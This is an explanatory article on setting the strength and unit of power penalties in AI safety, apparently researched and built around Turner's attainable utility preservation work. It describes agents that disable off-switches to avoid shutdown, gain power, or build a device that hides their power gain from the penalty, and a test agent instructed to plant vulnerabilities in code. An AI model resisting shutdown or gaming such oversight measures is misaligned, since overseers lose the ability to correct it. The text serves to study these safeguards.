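# Setting the strength and the unit of power penalties for highly capable AI agents

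## What a power penalty is and which two numbers its designer sets

A power penalty is an amount that the designer of an artificial agent subtracts from the agent's reward when an action changes its ability to achieve goals. It is one of a family of AI safety proposals, usually called impact measures, that aim to keep an agent with a badly written objective from doing great damage. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, introduced the best-known version in 2018 under the name attainable utility preservation, and most of the later theory is his or responds to his. The designer chooses two numbers. The coefficient, written λ, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of change in power, and the unit is the size of change that counts as one.

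### Value, attainable value and the no-op

The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns or computes how to collect reward. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. R is called the task reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward of 1 arriving t steps from now counts for γ^t. The designer builds the agent to maximize the discounted total.

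Two functions describe how well it could do. The value of a state, V∗(s), is the largest discounted total the agent can expect from s onwards. The value of an action, Q∗(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally ever after:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V∗ of the next state)

V∗(s) = the largest Q∗(s, a) among the available actions

Each quantity is an attainable value (Turner's term is attainable utility), meaning the reward the agent could collect under a given reward function, whether or not it ever does. The theory also assumes that the agent can always do nothing, an action called the no-op and written ∅.

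For example, a workshop robot earns a reward of 1 for every paperclip, makes one paperclip per step, and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A steady reward of 1 per step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A storeroom containing two more machines is open now but will lock permanently after this step. With three machines, the robot would make 3 paperclips per step, worth 30.

| Action now | Reward now | V∗ of the next state | Q∗ of the action |
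|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (no-op) | 0 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Make a clip | 1 | 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Fetch the machines | 0 | 30 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

The robot fetches the machines, although its reward function includes nothing about them, because having them increases the value it can attain later. In this literature, power means the value an agent can attain, measured by either its own reward function or many other reward functions.

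### Why a designer would charge for power

Turner is concerned about the same arithmetic in an agent that can acquire far more than paperclip machines. His "catastrophic convergence conjecture" holds that when the best plan for a badly specified goal is catastrophic, this tends to be because the plan gains power. An agent that resists shutdown or escapes confinement may have no ill will toward people, since both steps help with almost any goal. Turner derives the conjecture from the claims that people who keep control of the future can still make it go reasonably well, and that, realistically, agents take that control away only to serve their own goals. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that values harm for its own sake or one that mismanages a power grid and sets off a war. But if the conjecture is roughly right, a designer can prevent most catastrophes by removing the agent's incentive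 to gain power, without writing down what people value.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides some formal support. It defines the power of a state as the agent's average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, leaving out the reward for the present state (which the agent can no longer affect) and rescaling the rest to a per-step figure. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state forever, as after a shutdown, can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can move at once to a second state and settle in whichever of the two is better can expect the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. The theorems generalize this to environments with certain symmetries. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as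 many of the shuffled versions favor the action that keeps more options open as favor the alternative. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid it. The proofs cover optimal behavior in finite environments. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also pile up resources at the expense of others.

Philosophers dispute how much of the worry these theorems support. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power serves most goals, but thinks it may predict little about agents without a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not show agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, because a count of shuffled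 reward functions gives little information about the values an actual agent would have. A designer can want a power penalty without taking a side, as insurance against the agents that would seek such power, though the agent will then do less useful work.

### The general form of the penalty

In every version the agent maximizes the discounted sum of a modified reward:

penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ × (change in power caused by a) ÷ (unit)

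The first precise statement of the "change in power" most widely used comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂, and so on, which are reward functions other than the task reward. Each has its own action values Q∗₁, Q∗₂, …, and the change in power is the sum, over the whole set, of

|Q∗ᵢ(s, a) − Q∗ᵢ(s, ∅)|

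In words: for each auxiliary goal, how much better or worse placed is the agent after taking a than after doing nothing?

The baseline is "doing nothing at this step" because two alternatives give the agent bad incentives. If the designer compares the world with its starting state, the agent is penalized for every change that would have happened anyway, even the movement of a clock's hands, and has a reason to stop such changes. If the designer compares it with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own useful work. In one test environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it towards destruction. Under the never-acted baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase would have kept adding to its penalty. Comparing afresh at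 each step removes that incentive and guarantees that the no-op is never penalized.

Comparing single steps has its own weakness. If the workshop's storeroom door is always open, a robot that does nothing now can still fetch the machines on the next step. Its V∗ after the no-op is then 27 instead of 10, and the apparent gain from fetching shrinks from 20 to 3. Turner and colleagues found this problem in an environment where the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. The agent that compared single steps disabled the switch unless λ was greater than 1. A planning agent that compared "act, then wait until step nine" with "wait until step nine" did not disable it.

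The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized as much for losing power as for gaining it. A penalty on losses alone would seem natural for stopping the agent from breaking things, but it would not penalize escaping shutdown, which raises attainable value for nearly every goal.

### Auxiliary rewards or the agent's own reward

In the early experiments, the auxiliary rewards had to contain surprisingly little. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, 30 by default, and found that five were enough. In one small grid world, the shortest route to the goal irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner. An ordinary agent took that route, but the penalized agent went around. None of the random functions specifically rewarded protecting crates, but a crate stuck in a corner makes many states unreachable, which changes the attainable value for many goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects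 in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. There, a single random auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects.

Turner came to distrust this measure for very capable agents, because a clever enough plan might increase task reward while leaving every auxiliary value unchanged. For example, the auxiliary reward might be 1 for each step the agent stays switched on. The agent could build a device that monitors its behavior and, if the agent ever starts optimizing for survival, limits it to its original survival prospects. Its measured power would then stay the same however much power it gained for its actual task.

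His remedy was to measure power by the task reward R itself, which gives an own-reward penalty. Anything that makes the agent better able to maximize R then also increases its measured power, so that particular gap closes. Because the penalty only subtracts, the most penalized reward the agent can attain never exceeds the most task reward it can attain. Limiting the task reward it can attain therefore also limits the penalized reward it can attain.

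The change of measure requires two adjustments. First, Turner drops the immediate reward and compares only the V∗ of the states that follow. Comparing action values would penalize the workshop robot for making an ordinary paperclip, since Q∗ is 10 for making one and 9 for doing nothing. With V∗, making a clip carries no penalty (10 against 10), while fetching the machines counts as a gain of 20 (30 against 10). Second, he penalizes only increases, because a cautious agent will often pass up its best plan and should not be penalized for that.

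The own-reward penalty targets power and gives little protection against ordinary breakage. If a robot knocks over a vase that has no bearing on paperclips, its own attainable value doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. A penalty based on auxiliary rewards would probably have counted the vase.

### Why λ means nothing by itself

We can't tell whether a penalty with λ = 1 will make the workshop robot cautious unless we also know the unit of power. Fetching the machines is worth 27 to the robot, against 10 for staying put and making clips, an advantage of 17. Fetching them also raises its attainable value by 20. If the unit is 10, the robot gains two units of power and the penalty is 2, so it fetches the machines. If the unit is 0.5, it gains 40 units and the penalty is 40, so it stays at its bench. Turner's various proposals divide by the agent's whole attainable value after a no-op, by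 the effect of a small reference action, or by what the agent forgoes by doing nothing, so the size of the penalty for a given λ depends on which proposal the designer uses.

The scale of the task reward matters just as much. Giving the robot a reward of 100 per clip instead of 1 doesn't change its best unpenalized plan, because every plan's total grows by the same factor, but it makes the penalty smaller relative to the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer multiplies the task reward by a positive number c and leaves the auxiliary rewards alone, the designer must also multiply λ by c to keep the optimal behavior the same. Multiplying the auxiliary rewards by c multiplies the raw change in power by c, but this factor cancels if the unit is itself a change in power computed from the same rewards.

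With an own-reward penalty, the choice of λ depends more closely on the choice of unit. If the unit is fixed, multiplying R by c multiplies both the reward and the penalty by c, so λ can stay the same. If the unit is itself an attainable value for R, it also scales by c, which leaves the penalty unchanged while the reward is multiplied by c. λ must then be multiplied by c to keep the same balance. The default of λ = 0.67 in the grid-world experiments therefore applies to tasks that give a reward of 1 on completion, with one particular unit, and is no guide to setting λ in any other system.

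In a grid world, these scales stay where the designer sets them. A more capable agent can change them even if no one edits the reward function. Suppose the workshop robot has an own-reward penalty whose unit is its attainable value after a no-op, which is 10. Fetching the machines incurs a penalty of 2λ and brings an advantage of 17, so any λ above 8.5 keeps the robot out of the storeroom. Now suppose the robot improves until each machine makes 100 clips per step. Its attainable value after a no-op rises to 1,000, and fetching the machines would still triple it, so the penalty is still 2λ. But the advantage has grown to 1,700, so the designer would need a λ above 850, and a λ of, say, 10 would no longer keep the robot out. If the unit had stayed frozen at 10, the threshold would have stayed at 8.5.

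That calculation is easy because the workshop holds only one temptation and the designer knows its size. The designer of a highly capable agent doesn't know what the agent will be able to attain or which plans it will find. Can a coefficient and a unit chosen in advance keep a catastrophic gain of power unattractive as the agent improves, and still leave it willing to do useful work?

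## How the coefficient trades reward against power

The role of λ is easiest to see while the unit of power stays fixed. Each plan the agent could follow then comes down to two numbers. U is the total task reward the plan earns. I is the total penalty it incurs before λ multiplies it, which is the discounted sum of its changes in power, counted in units. Over the whole plan the agent therefore receives

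U − λI

and it follows the plan for which this total is largest.

### The switching rule

Compare a modest plan with a bolder one that earns more reward and gains more power. Write ΔU for the extra reward and ΔI for the extra penalty. The bolder plan comes out ahead when ΔU is greater than λ × ΔI, or equivalently when

λ < ΔU ÷ ΔI

The agent is indifferent between the two plans when λ equals ΔU ÷ ΔI, and it chooses the modest plan at any higher λ. For the workshop robot, the other plan earns 17 more reward and adds two more units of penalty, so the threshold is 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5.

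The rule holds for any penalty that λ multiplies, whether or not it measures power. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that choose which software tools to use. Each tool has a fixed risk rating, which is 4 for a high-risk tool, and the agent weighs the length of a path to its goal against λ times the risk of the tools on it. No path in the benchmark is longer than six steps, so avoiding a risky tool adds at most five steps, and a λ of 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 is enough to make the safe path worthwhile. In tests, the agents switched to safe paths at a λ between 0.5 and 1, which corresponds to a detour of two to four steps. The designer of a power penalty usually doesn't know ΔU and ΔI in advance, as the designer does here.

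### Mowing lawns and delivering newspapers

Turner illustrates the rule with a person choosing between odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 and takes one hour, a newspaper route pays $45 and takes four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 and takes one hour. Money plays the part of reward and time the part of the penalty, so λ is the value in dollars that the person puts on an hour. (Turner divides the penalty by a number he calls R, which is 1/λ and has nothing to do with the reward function R. A large R makes an agent bold, whereas a large λ makes it cautious.)

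| Value of an hour (λ) | Do nothing | Mow | Garden | Newspapers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0 | −5 | −10 | −55 | Do nothing |
| $11.25 | 0 | 8.75 | 3.75 | 0 | Mow |
| $5 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 25 | Newspapers |

The person should deliver newspapers only if an hour of their time is worth less than about $8.33. Mowing pays $20 for one hour, and the newspaper route pays only $25 more for three more hours, or about $8.33 for each. The route's average pay of $45 ÷ 4 = $11.25 an hour is the wrong threshold, because if an hour is worth $10, the route leaves a surplus of $5 and mowing leaves $10. Gardening is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same hour.

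The λ needed to deter a bold plan depends on what else the agent could do. If the newspaper route were the only job, the person would take it whenever they valued their time at less than $11.25 an hour. With the lawn also available, a value of $8.33 is enough to make them turn down the route. Similarly, a designer can lower the λ needed to deter an ambitious plan by giving the agent a good modest way to do its task.

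Turner also proves that as λ falls, the agent moves through its plans in order of increasing penalty and never returns to one it has left. Lowering λ raises each plan's total by the size of the reduction times I, so a plan with a larger penalty gains more. Once it has overtaken a plan with a smaller penalty, lowering λ further widens its lead. Each switch also brings less extra reward per extra unit of penalty than the one before. In the example, the first hour of mowing brings $20 and the hours after that bring $8.33 each.

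### Inaction at one end, ordinary maximizing at the other

If λ is large enough, the agent chooses a plan with the smallest possible penalty, almost regardless of its reward. In Turner's extreme example, one plan has a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.99, and another has a reward of a billion and a penalty of 1. The agent prefers the first plan once λ exceeds 100 billion (a billion divided by 0.01). Doing nothing (the no-op) has a penalty of zero, so if every useful action changes the agent's power at least slightly, an agent with a large enough λ does nothing.

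Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, derive the λ at and above which the agent always falls back on the baseline. To find it, they divide each action's advantage in reward over the baseline by its penalty, in every situation, and take the largest ratio. Their proof requires a finite number of situations and actions, and some penalty on every action other than the baseline. The workshop robot with an own-reward penalty doesn't meet the second condition, because making a paperclip leaves its attainable value at 10 and so incurs no penalty. It will keep making clips however large λ is. This is an attractive feature of that penalty, though few real tasks are likely to leave an agent's attainable value exactly unchanged.

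In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. That loss counted as exactly 1 in the unit they used, so the net reward for success was 1 − λ. At small values of λ, the agent again caused side effects in the world with the crate.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for checkable violations, such as running a destructive command. The same tradeoff applies to these penalties, although they are not power penalties. When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task and kept the penalty, which has the same effect as making λ infinite, task success fell to zero in every training run. They call this the "inaction trap". It can also occur at a moderate λ. Early in training on a hard task, every attempt may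 fail and so earn the same task reward. ΔU is then zero, and any positive λ favors doing less.

Their remedy keeps the task reward as the main incentive, adds a credit for permitted actions, and starts the agent with a few examples of compliant behavior. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks carried out with shell commands, an agent trained with a penalty averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for one trained on the outcome alone. It also issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about four, so it had not become passive. Both agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so this is weak evidence about how much a penalty reduces useful work.

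As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary maximizer. Turner proves that the plan with the highest reward is always the last to become optimal as λ falls. At a λ just above zero, the penalty only breaks ties between equally rewarding plans. How close to zero λ must be depends on how much extra reward the best plan earns over the runner-up for each extra unit of power. If it earns one ten-millionth more reward and gains one more unit of power, the agent rejects it at any λ above one ten-millionth. Even a small coefficient therefore stops an agent from gaining power for almost no benefit, but it doesn't stop a plan whose extra power brings a lot of reward, which is the case that worries people about capable agents.

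The two extremes can produce very different results in realistic work. Overman and Bayati had a coding agent write three patches of differing thoroughness for each of 300 real software issues. In about half the cases, they secretly instructed it to put a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. With λ = 0, the system always submitted that patch, which solved 29% of the issues but contained a vulnerability in 55% of cases. The baseline system always submitted the minimal patch, which introduced no vulnerabilities but solved only 12% of the issues.

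### Useful plans that no coefficient selects

There may be no value of λ at which the agent does something useful and moderate, rather than doing nothing or maximizing without restraint. The following numbers are a new illustration, not Turner's. An agent can do nothing (reward 0, penalty 0), follow a useful plan (reward 0.3, penalty 4), or follow a catastrophic plan (reward 1, penalty 10). The last column shows the catastrophic plan with a penalty of 40 instead.

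| λ | Nothing | Useful plan | Catastrophe, penalty 10 | Catastrophe, penalty 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −3.80 |
| 0.08 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

When the catastrophe has a penalty of 10, the useful plan never has the highest total. It is better than doing nothing only when λ is below 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075, but the catastrophe is better than both once λ falls below 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. A designer who started with a high λ and lowered it until the agent acted would see it go straight from inaction to catastrophe, with no intermediate behavior that might serve as a warning.

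Raising the catastrophe's penalty to 40 solves the problem. The catastrophe then beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.025, and it beats the useful plan only when λ is below 0.7 ÷ 36, or about 0.019. The useful plan is therefore optimal for any λ between about 0.019 and 0.075. Such a range exists only if the useful plan earns more reward per unit of penalty than the catastrophe. The useful plan earns 0.075, while the catastrophe earns 0.1 with a penalty of 10 and 0.025 with a penalty of 40. For these rewards, the catastrophe's penalty must exceed 1 ÷ 0.075, or about 13.3, for any λ to make the agent useful. The catastrophe's penalty must exceed the useful plan's by a larger factor than its reward does, so a measure of power that only ranks the catastrophe as worse may not be enough.

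A hard limit on power would handle the bad case. If the agent had to choose the most rewarding plan with a penalty of at most 5, it would choose the useful one. Turner's Lemma 3 shows that every plan that is optimal for some λ is also optimal under some hard limit. If a plan is optimal for a given λ, the limit can be set at that plan's own penalty. Any plan within this limit that earned more reward would also have a higher U − λI, so the first plan could not have been optimal. The converse is false, because the useful plan in the bad case is optimal under a hard limit but not for any λ.

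The same difficulty arises wherever designers replace a requirement with a fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove it for a small problem in which the task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit. The solution is an intermediate x. But with a coefficient below 1, the penalized answer jumps to π/2, which breaks the limit, and with a coefficient above 1 it jumps to 0, which is needlessly cautious. In general, if one plots each plan's reward against its penalty and stretches a string over the top of the points, a fixed coefficient can select only plans that touch the string. In the bad case, the string runs from doing nothing to the catastrophe and passes above the useful plan, at a reward of 0.4 compared with the plan's 0.3.

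Ramirez and colleagues also tried 20 coefficients, spanning six orders of magnitude, on a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none produced an average of 70%. They concede that a finer search might have found one that did. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and penalties for preferences or for proxy measures with no clear threshold.

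A power penalty fits neither description neatly. Avoiding catastrophe is surely non-negotiable, but measured power is only a proxy, and nobody knows the level at which catastrophes begin. A limit of 5 works in the example only because the numbers are given.

Turner prefers the linear penalty because it tends to keep catastrophes further from the useful plans. Suppose the large catastrophe has a penalty of 40, and a smaller one has a reward of 0.31 and a penalty of 5. A designer who set the limit at 5 instead of 4 would allow the smaller catastrophe. The linear penalty skips some bad plans as well as some good ones, and no λ makes this catastrophe optimal, because it offers only 0.01 more reward than the useful plan for an extra unit of power.

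### A coefficient that is always large enough

Overman and Bayati prove a bound that requires only two numbers, whereas the calculations so far required a complete list of plans. In their setting, the agent chooses among candidate actions, one of which is a baseline such as doing nothing. Each overseer in a group scores every action. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between the overseer's scores for that action and for the baseline. This is Turner's formula with the auxiliary action values replaced by any scoring function, such as a rating from a smaller language model.

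Let B be the largest advantage in reward that any available action has over the baseline, in any situation, and let κ (kappa) be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Then the agent never takes a harmful action if

λ ≥ B ÷ κ

A harmful action earns at most B more reward than the baseline, and its penalty is at least κ, which the coefficient scales to at least λ × κ. If λ is at least B ÷ κ, the scaled penalty is at least B, so the harmful action is no better than the baseline, which is always available and has no penalty. If the two tie, the agent must choose the baseline, but a λ strictly greater than B ÷ κ rules out ties. The argument doesn't depend on the length of an action, so it also holds for whole plans.

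If the catastrophe carries a penalty of 40, then B is 1, κ is 40, and the bound gives λ ≥ 0.025, which is well within the range where the agent follows the useful plan. If the penalty is 10, the bound gives λ ≥ 0.1, where the agent is safe but does nothing. The bound guarantees only that the agent does no harm. For the agent to be useful as well, its useful plan must earn more than B ÷ κ per unit of penalty. Turner's buffer theorem, discussed in a later section, builds on a comparison of this kind.

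The bound is also higher than it needs to be. It compares harmful actions with the baseline alone, as if the newspaper route were the only job on offer, so it gives $11.25 when $8.33 would be enough. It may also take B from one action and κ from another. Suppose one harmful plan has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 40, and a second has a reward of 0.01 and a penalty of 1. A λ of 0.025 is enough to make both no better than doing nothing. But B and κ are both 1, so the bound sets λ to 1, which is 40 times higher and would leave the agent idle. A designer could avoid this by matching each harmful plan's reward to its own penalty, but that would require the kind of list that the bound was meant to replace.

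B must be finite for the bound to exist. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) made this point in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* about an earlier penalty of the same form. They proposed that the agent maximize u − μR, where u is the task goal, R is the agent's impact on the world and μ plays the part of λ. If u is unbounded, the agent might find a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a reward of 10^1000, and no coefficient that a designer would plausibly choose could deter it. They therefore put a ceiling on u but not on the penalty. They also want a score close to the ceiling to be fairly easy to reach, and the switching rule shows why this helps. If a modest plan already scores 0.95 out of a possible 1, a bolder plan can add at most 0.05, so a much smaller λ is enough to make the agent settle for the modest one.

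κ must be greater than zero, which is a demand on the measure of power and can't be met by raising λ. If a harmful action leaves every score unchanged, its penalty is zero and stays at zero whatever number multiplies it. The agent that gained power for its task while a device kept its auxiliary values constant would be such a case, and so would the own-reward agent that knocks over a vase. Harm that builds up from many individually harmless actions is another possible gap, unless the designer applies the bound to whole plans.

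Small errors in the scores can also raise the sufficient λ. Overman and Bayati show that if the overseers' errors on any one action add up to at most σ, the smallest penalty on a harmful action, κ, can fall by as much as 2σ, because the overseers may misjudge both the action and the baseline. If κ would be 10 with perfect scores and σ is 4, κ is only certain to be at least 2, so the sufficient λ becomes five times as large. At σ = 5, κ could fall to zero, and the guarantee no longer holds.

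Finally, the baseline must be harmless. Doing nothing is usually safe for a robot at a workbench, but not for a system steering a car. Where harm comes in degrees, Overman and Bayati offer a weaker result. If every action's penalty is at least c times the harm it does, then a λ of B ÷ (c × ε) rules out every action with a harm of ε or more. Halving the harm the designer will tolerate doubles this coefficient.

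Overman and Bayati don't expect a designer to know B and κ, so their method adjusts λ from observed harm. B and κ can also change as an agent becomes more capable. κ counts units, so its size depends on which unit the designer chooses.

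## Dividing by everything the agent could attain

Suppose the designer of the workshop robot measures its power partly by an auxiliary reward for sweeping the floor. If each clean square meter earns 1 point, blocking a doorway lowers the attainable value of sweeping from 12 to 9, so the change in power is 3. If each square meter earns 100 points, the change is 300. The best way of sweeping is the same under either scoring, because multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves optimal behavior, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes in a study of what an observer can infer about an agent's rewards from its behavior. With the same λ, though, the penalty for blocking the doorway would be 100 times as large under the second scoring.

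Unless the designer chooses a suitable unit, λ therefore has to both set the agent's caution and convert the penalty's units into those of the reward, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In one of their examples, an AI system running a chemical plant is rewarded for its rate of production and penalized for the mass of its waste. There λ is the amount of reward subtracted per kilogram of waste, and a designer who switched to grams without changing λ would multiply the penalty by 1,000. Lindner and his coauthors make a partial exception for power penalties, which already measure utility. But utility has no natural scale either, so there is no fixed rate for converting points for sweeping into points for paperclips.

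Other kinds of penalty have the same problem. *IncentRL* (2026) penalizes an agent for outcomes that depart from a preferred distribution. The right coefficient depends on the scale of the task reward and on how the designer writes down and smooths the preferences.

### Change as a fraction of the total

Turner and colleagues deal with the conversion by dividing the raw change by a quantity they call SCALE:

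SCALE(s) = Q∗₁(s, ∅) + Q∗₂(s, ∅) + …

SCALE is the total value the agent could still attain across all the auxiliary rewards if it did nothing at this step. The penalty is λ times the summed changes in attainable value, divided by SCALE. For blocking the doorway, this is λ × 3 ÷ 12 with the first scoring and λ × 300 ÷ 1,200 with the second, which is 0.25λ both times. The penalty now depends on the percentage change in attainable value, and λ is the penalty for a 100% change.

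SCALE has to be greater than zero, so Turner and colleagues use it only when every auxiliary reward is positive. SCALE also depends on the state, so the unit changes as the agent moves around. A loss of 3 is a quarter of the total when a robot can attain 12 and a tenth when it can attain 30.

With several auxiliary rewards, the division cancels a scaling factor only if all the rewards share it. Suppose the designer adds a reward for stacking boxes that also has an attainable value of 12 and isn't affected by the blocked doorway. The change is then 3 out of 24, or 12.5%. Multiplying only the sweeping reward by 100 makes it 300 out of 1,212, or about 25%, while multiplying only the stacking reward by 100 makes it 3 out of 1,212, or about 0.25%. The auxiliary reward with the largest numbers dominates the measure. Turner and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by drawing all the auxiliary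 rewards from the same range, 0 to 1. A designer with a more varied set could divide the change for each reward by that reward's attainable value and average the results, which is how Turner described the method in a later, less formal account.

### Reading λ in the grid worlds

Dividing by SCALE lets the designer work out, before running anything, the value of λ at which finishing stops being worthwhile. In most of the grid worlds that value is 1, because finishing reduces every Q∗ᵢ to zero. The summed change then equals SCALE, regardless of which auxiliary rewards were randomly drawn or how many there are, so the penalty is λ and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ.

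Without the division, it would be hard to guess the threshold λ at which finishing the task stops being worthwhile. With the default discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of at most 1 per step has an attainable value of at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250. The values of the default 30 auxiliary rewards could add up to 7,500. The threshold could then be as low as 1 ÷ 7,500, or about 0.00013, and it would change with every new draw of auxiliary rewards.

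At the default λ of 0.67, the reward for finishing is 0.33. The agent sets out for the goal only if the penalties along the way total less than that. Ignoring discounting, this lets it change its attainable value by up to about 49% in total. Within this limit, it still looks for the route that loses the least to penalties and delay. Suppose pushing the crate into the corner would destroy 10% of the agent's attainable value (an invented figure), and going around takes two extra steps. At a discount factor of 0.996, a two-step delay reduces the reward for finishing by only about 0.8%, so the agent does better to take the detour at any λ above about 0.07. This fits the experiments, in which side effects in the crate world appeared only as λ became small.

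The discount factor affects this reading too, because it determines how large the total is. If the agent is standing on the best cell for some auxiliary reward, stepping off and coming back loses at most a fraction γ(1 − γ) of what it could attain. That is 25% when γ is 0.5 and 0.4% when γ is 0.996. Consistent with this, Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors produced a substantial penalty for merely moving.

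The landmark at λ = 1 marks where useful work ends, not where gaining power becomes unattractive, as the off-switch environment shows. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250, and waiting one step before disabling it gives 249. The difference of 1 is 0.4% of SCALE, so at λ = 1 the penalty for permanently escaping shutdown is 0.004. The agent that compared single steps left the switch alone when λ was above 1 only because reaching the goal was no longer worthwhile.

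Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ expresses how badly the designer thinks the task reward might be misspecified. This can't be literally true, because SCALE standardizes the penalty but not the reward. A designer who multiplies the task reward by 100 must also multiply λ by 100 to keep the same balance, even though they have learned nothing about the reward's faults. In the grid worlds, λ is easy to interpret because the task reward is also exactly 1.

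### Doing without the division

Turner and colleagues left SCALE out of their later experiments in large worlds based on the Game of Life. They penalized the average raw change in attainable value and gradually raised λ during training, from 0.001 to a default final value of 0.1. They also tried larger final values on one task. The side-effect score in the table measures how much the agent disturbed green patterns it should have left alone, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

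| Final λ | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Here the agent has already lost most of its reward at λ = 0.5 and still earns a little at λ = 1, so nothing special happens at 1. A designer who carried over the grid-world default of 0.67 would have had a nearly useless agent, and could have discovered this only by trying it. The search didn't take much work, though. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on this one task and used them on three others, where the penalized agent caused between 39% and about 75% of the side effects of an unpenalized one. Turner later said he would probably drop the division because it wasn't worth the complication.

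Overman and Bayati also omit SCALE, reasoning that their method tunes λ anyway. Tuning λ can make up for omitting a constant unit, since doubling such a unit has the same effect as halving λ. But SCALE varies from state to state, and no single λ can reproduce that, so omitting it changes which situations make the agent most cautious, as well as how cautious it is overall.

### Adding a constant

Like multiplication, adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves behavior unchanged. An agent that receives 9 extra points at every step, whatever it does, has no reason to act differently. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows that an extra b points per step raise attainable value by b ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the workshop's discount factor of 0.9, 9 extra points per step raise every attainable value by 90. *Relative Value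 Learning* (2026) proves that the differences between values stay the same.

Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward's attainable values alters the percentage change an action causes. Suppose the attainable value is 10 after a no-op and 12 after some action, a change of 2 and a ratio of 0.2. If 90 is added to both, the values become 100 and 102. The change is still 2, but the ratio falls to 0.02. The penalty for the same effect on the world is then a tenth as large, and the designer would need a λ ten times as large to restore it.

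Subtracting constants can cause worse problems. If both values fall by 9, to 1 and 3, the ratio rises to 2. If they fall by 10, the formula divides by zero. If they fall by 11, to −1 and 1, the ratio is −2 and the agent earns a bonus for changing its power. Requiring auxiliary rewards to be positive excludes the last two cases, but the designer can still choose from a wide range of zero points, each of which gives a different penalty.

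Temperatures have the same problem. A rise from 10 °C to 12 °C is 20% in Celsius but 0.7% in kelvins. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) similarly warns that if a statistical model of utility allows an arbitrary constant in the level of utility, any percentage of that level depends on the constant.

A designer can accidentally shift the unit by a different amount in each state. Potential shaping, a standard way to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward function, lowers the total reward of every plan that starts in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the changes that preserve optimal behavior. Q∗(s, a) and Q∗(s, ∅) both fall by Φ(s), so the raw change in power stays the same. But SCALE also falls by Φ(s), so hints meant only to speed up learning make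 the agent more cautious in some states and less cautious in others.

The grid-world landmark does not reveal any of this. Suppose the agent can attain 200 for some auxiliary reward, and pushing the crate would reduce that by 20, or 10%. If the designer adds 9 points per step, the attainable value rises by 9 × 250 = 2,250, to 2,450, and pushing the crate reduces it by only 0.8%. The penalty for pushing the crate has fallen by a factor of 12. Finishing the level still reduces the attainable value to zero, provided the extra points stop when the episode ends, so the penalty for finishing is still exactly λ. A designer who checked only that the agent stops finishing when λ exceeds 1 would therefore conclude, wrongly, that the unit was working as before.

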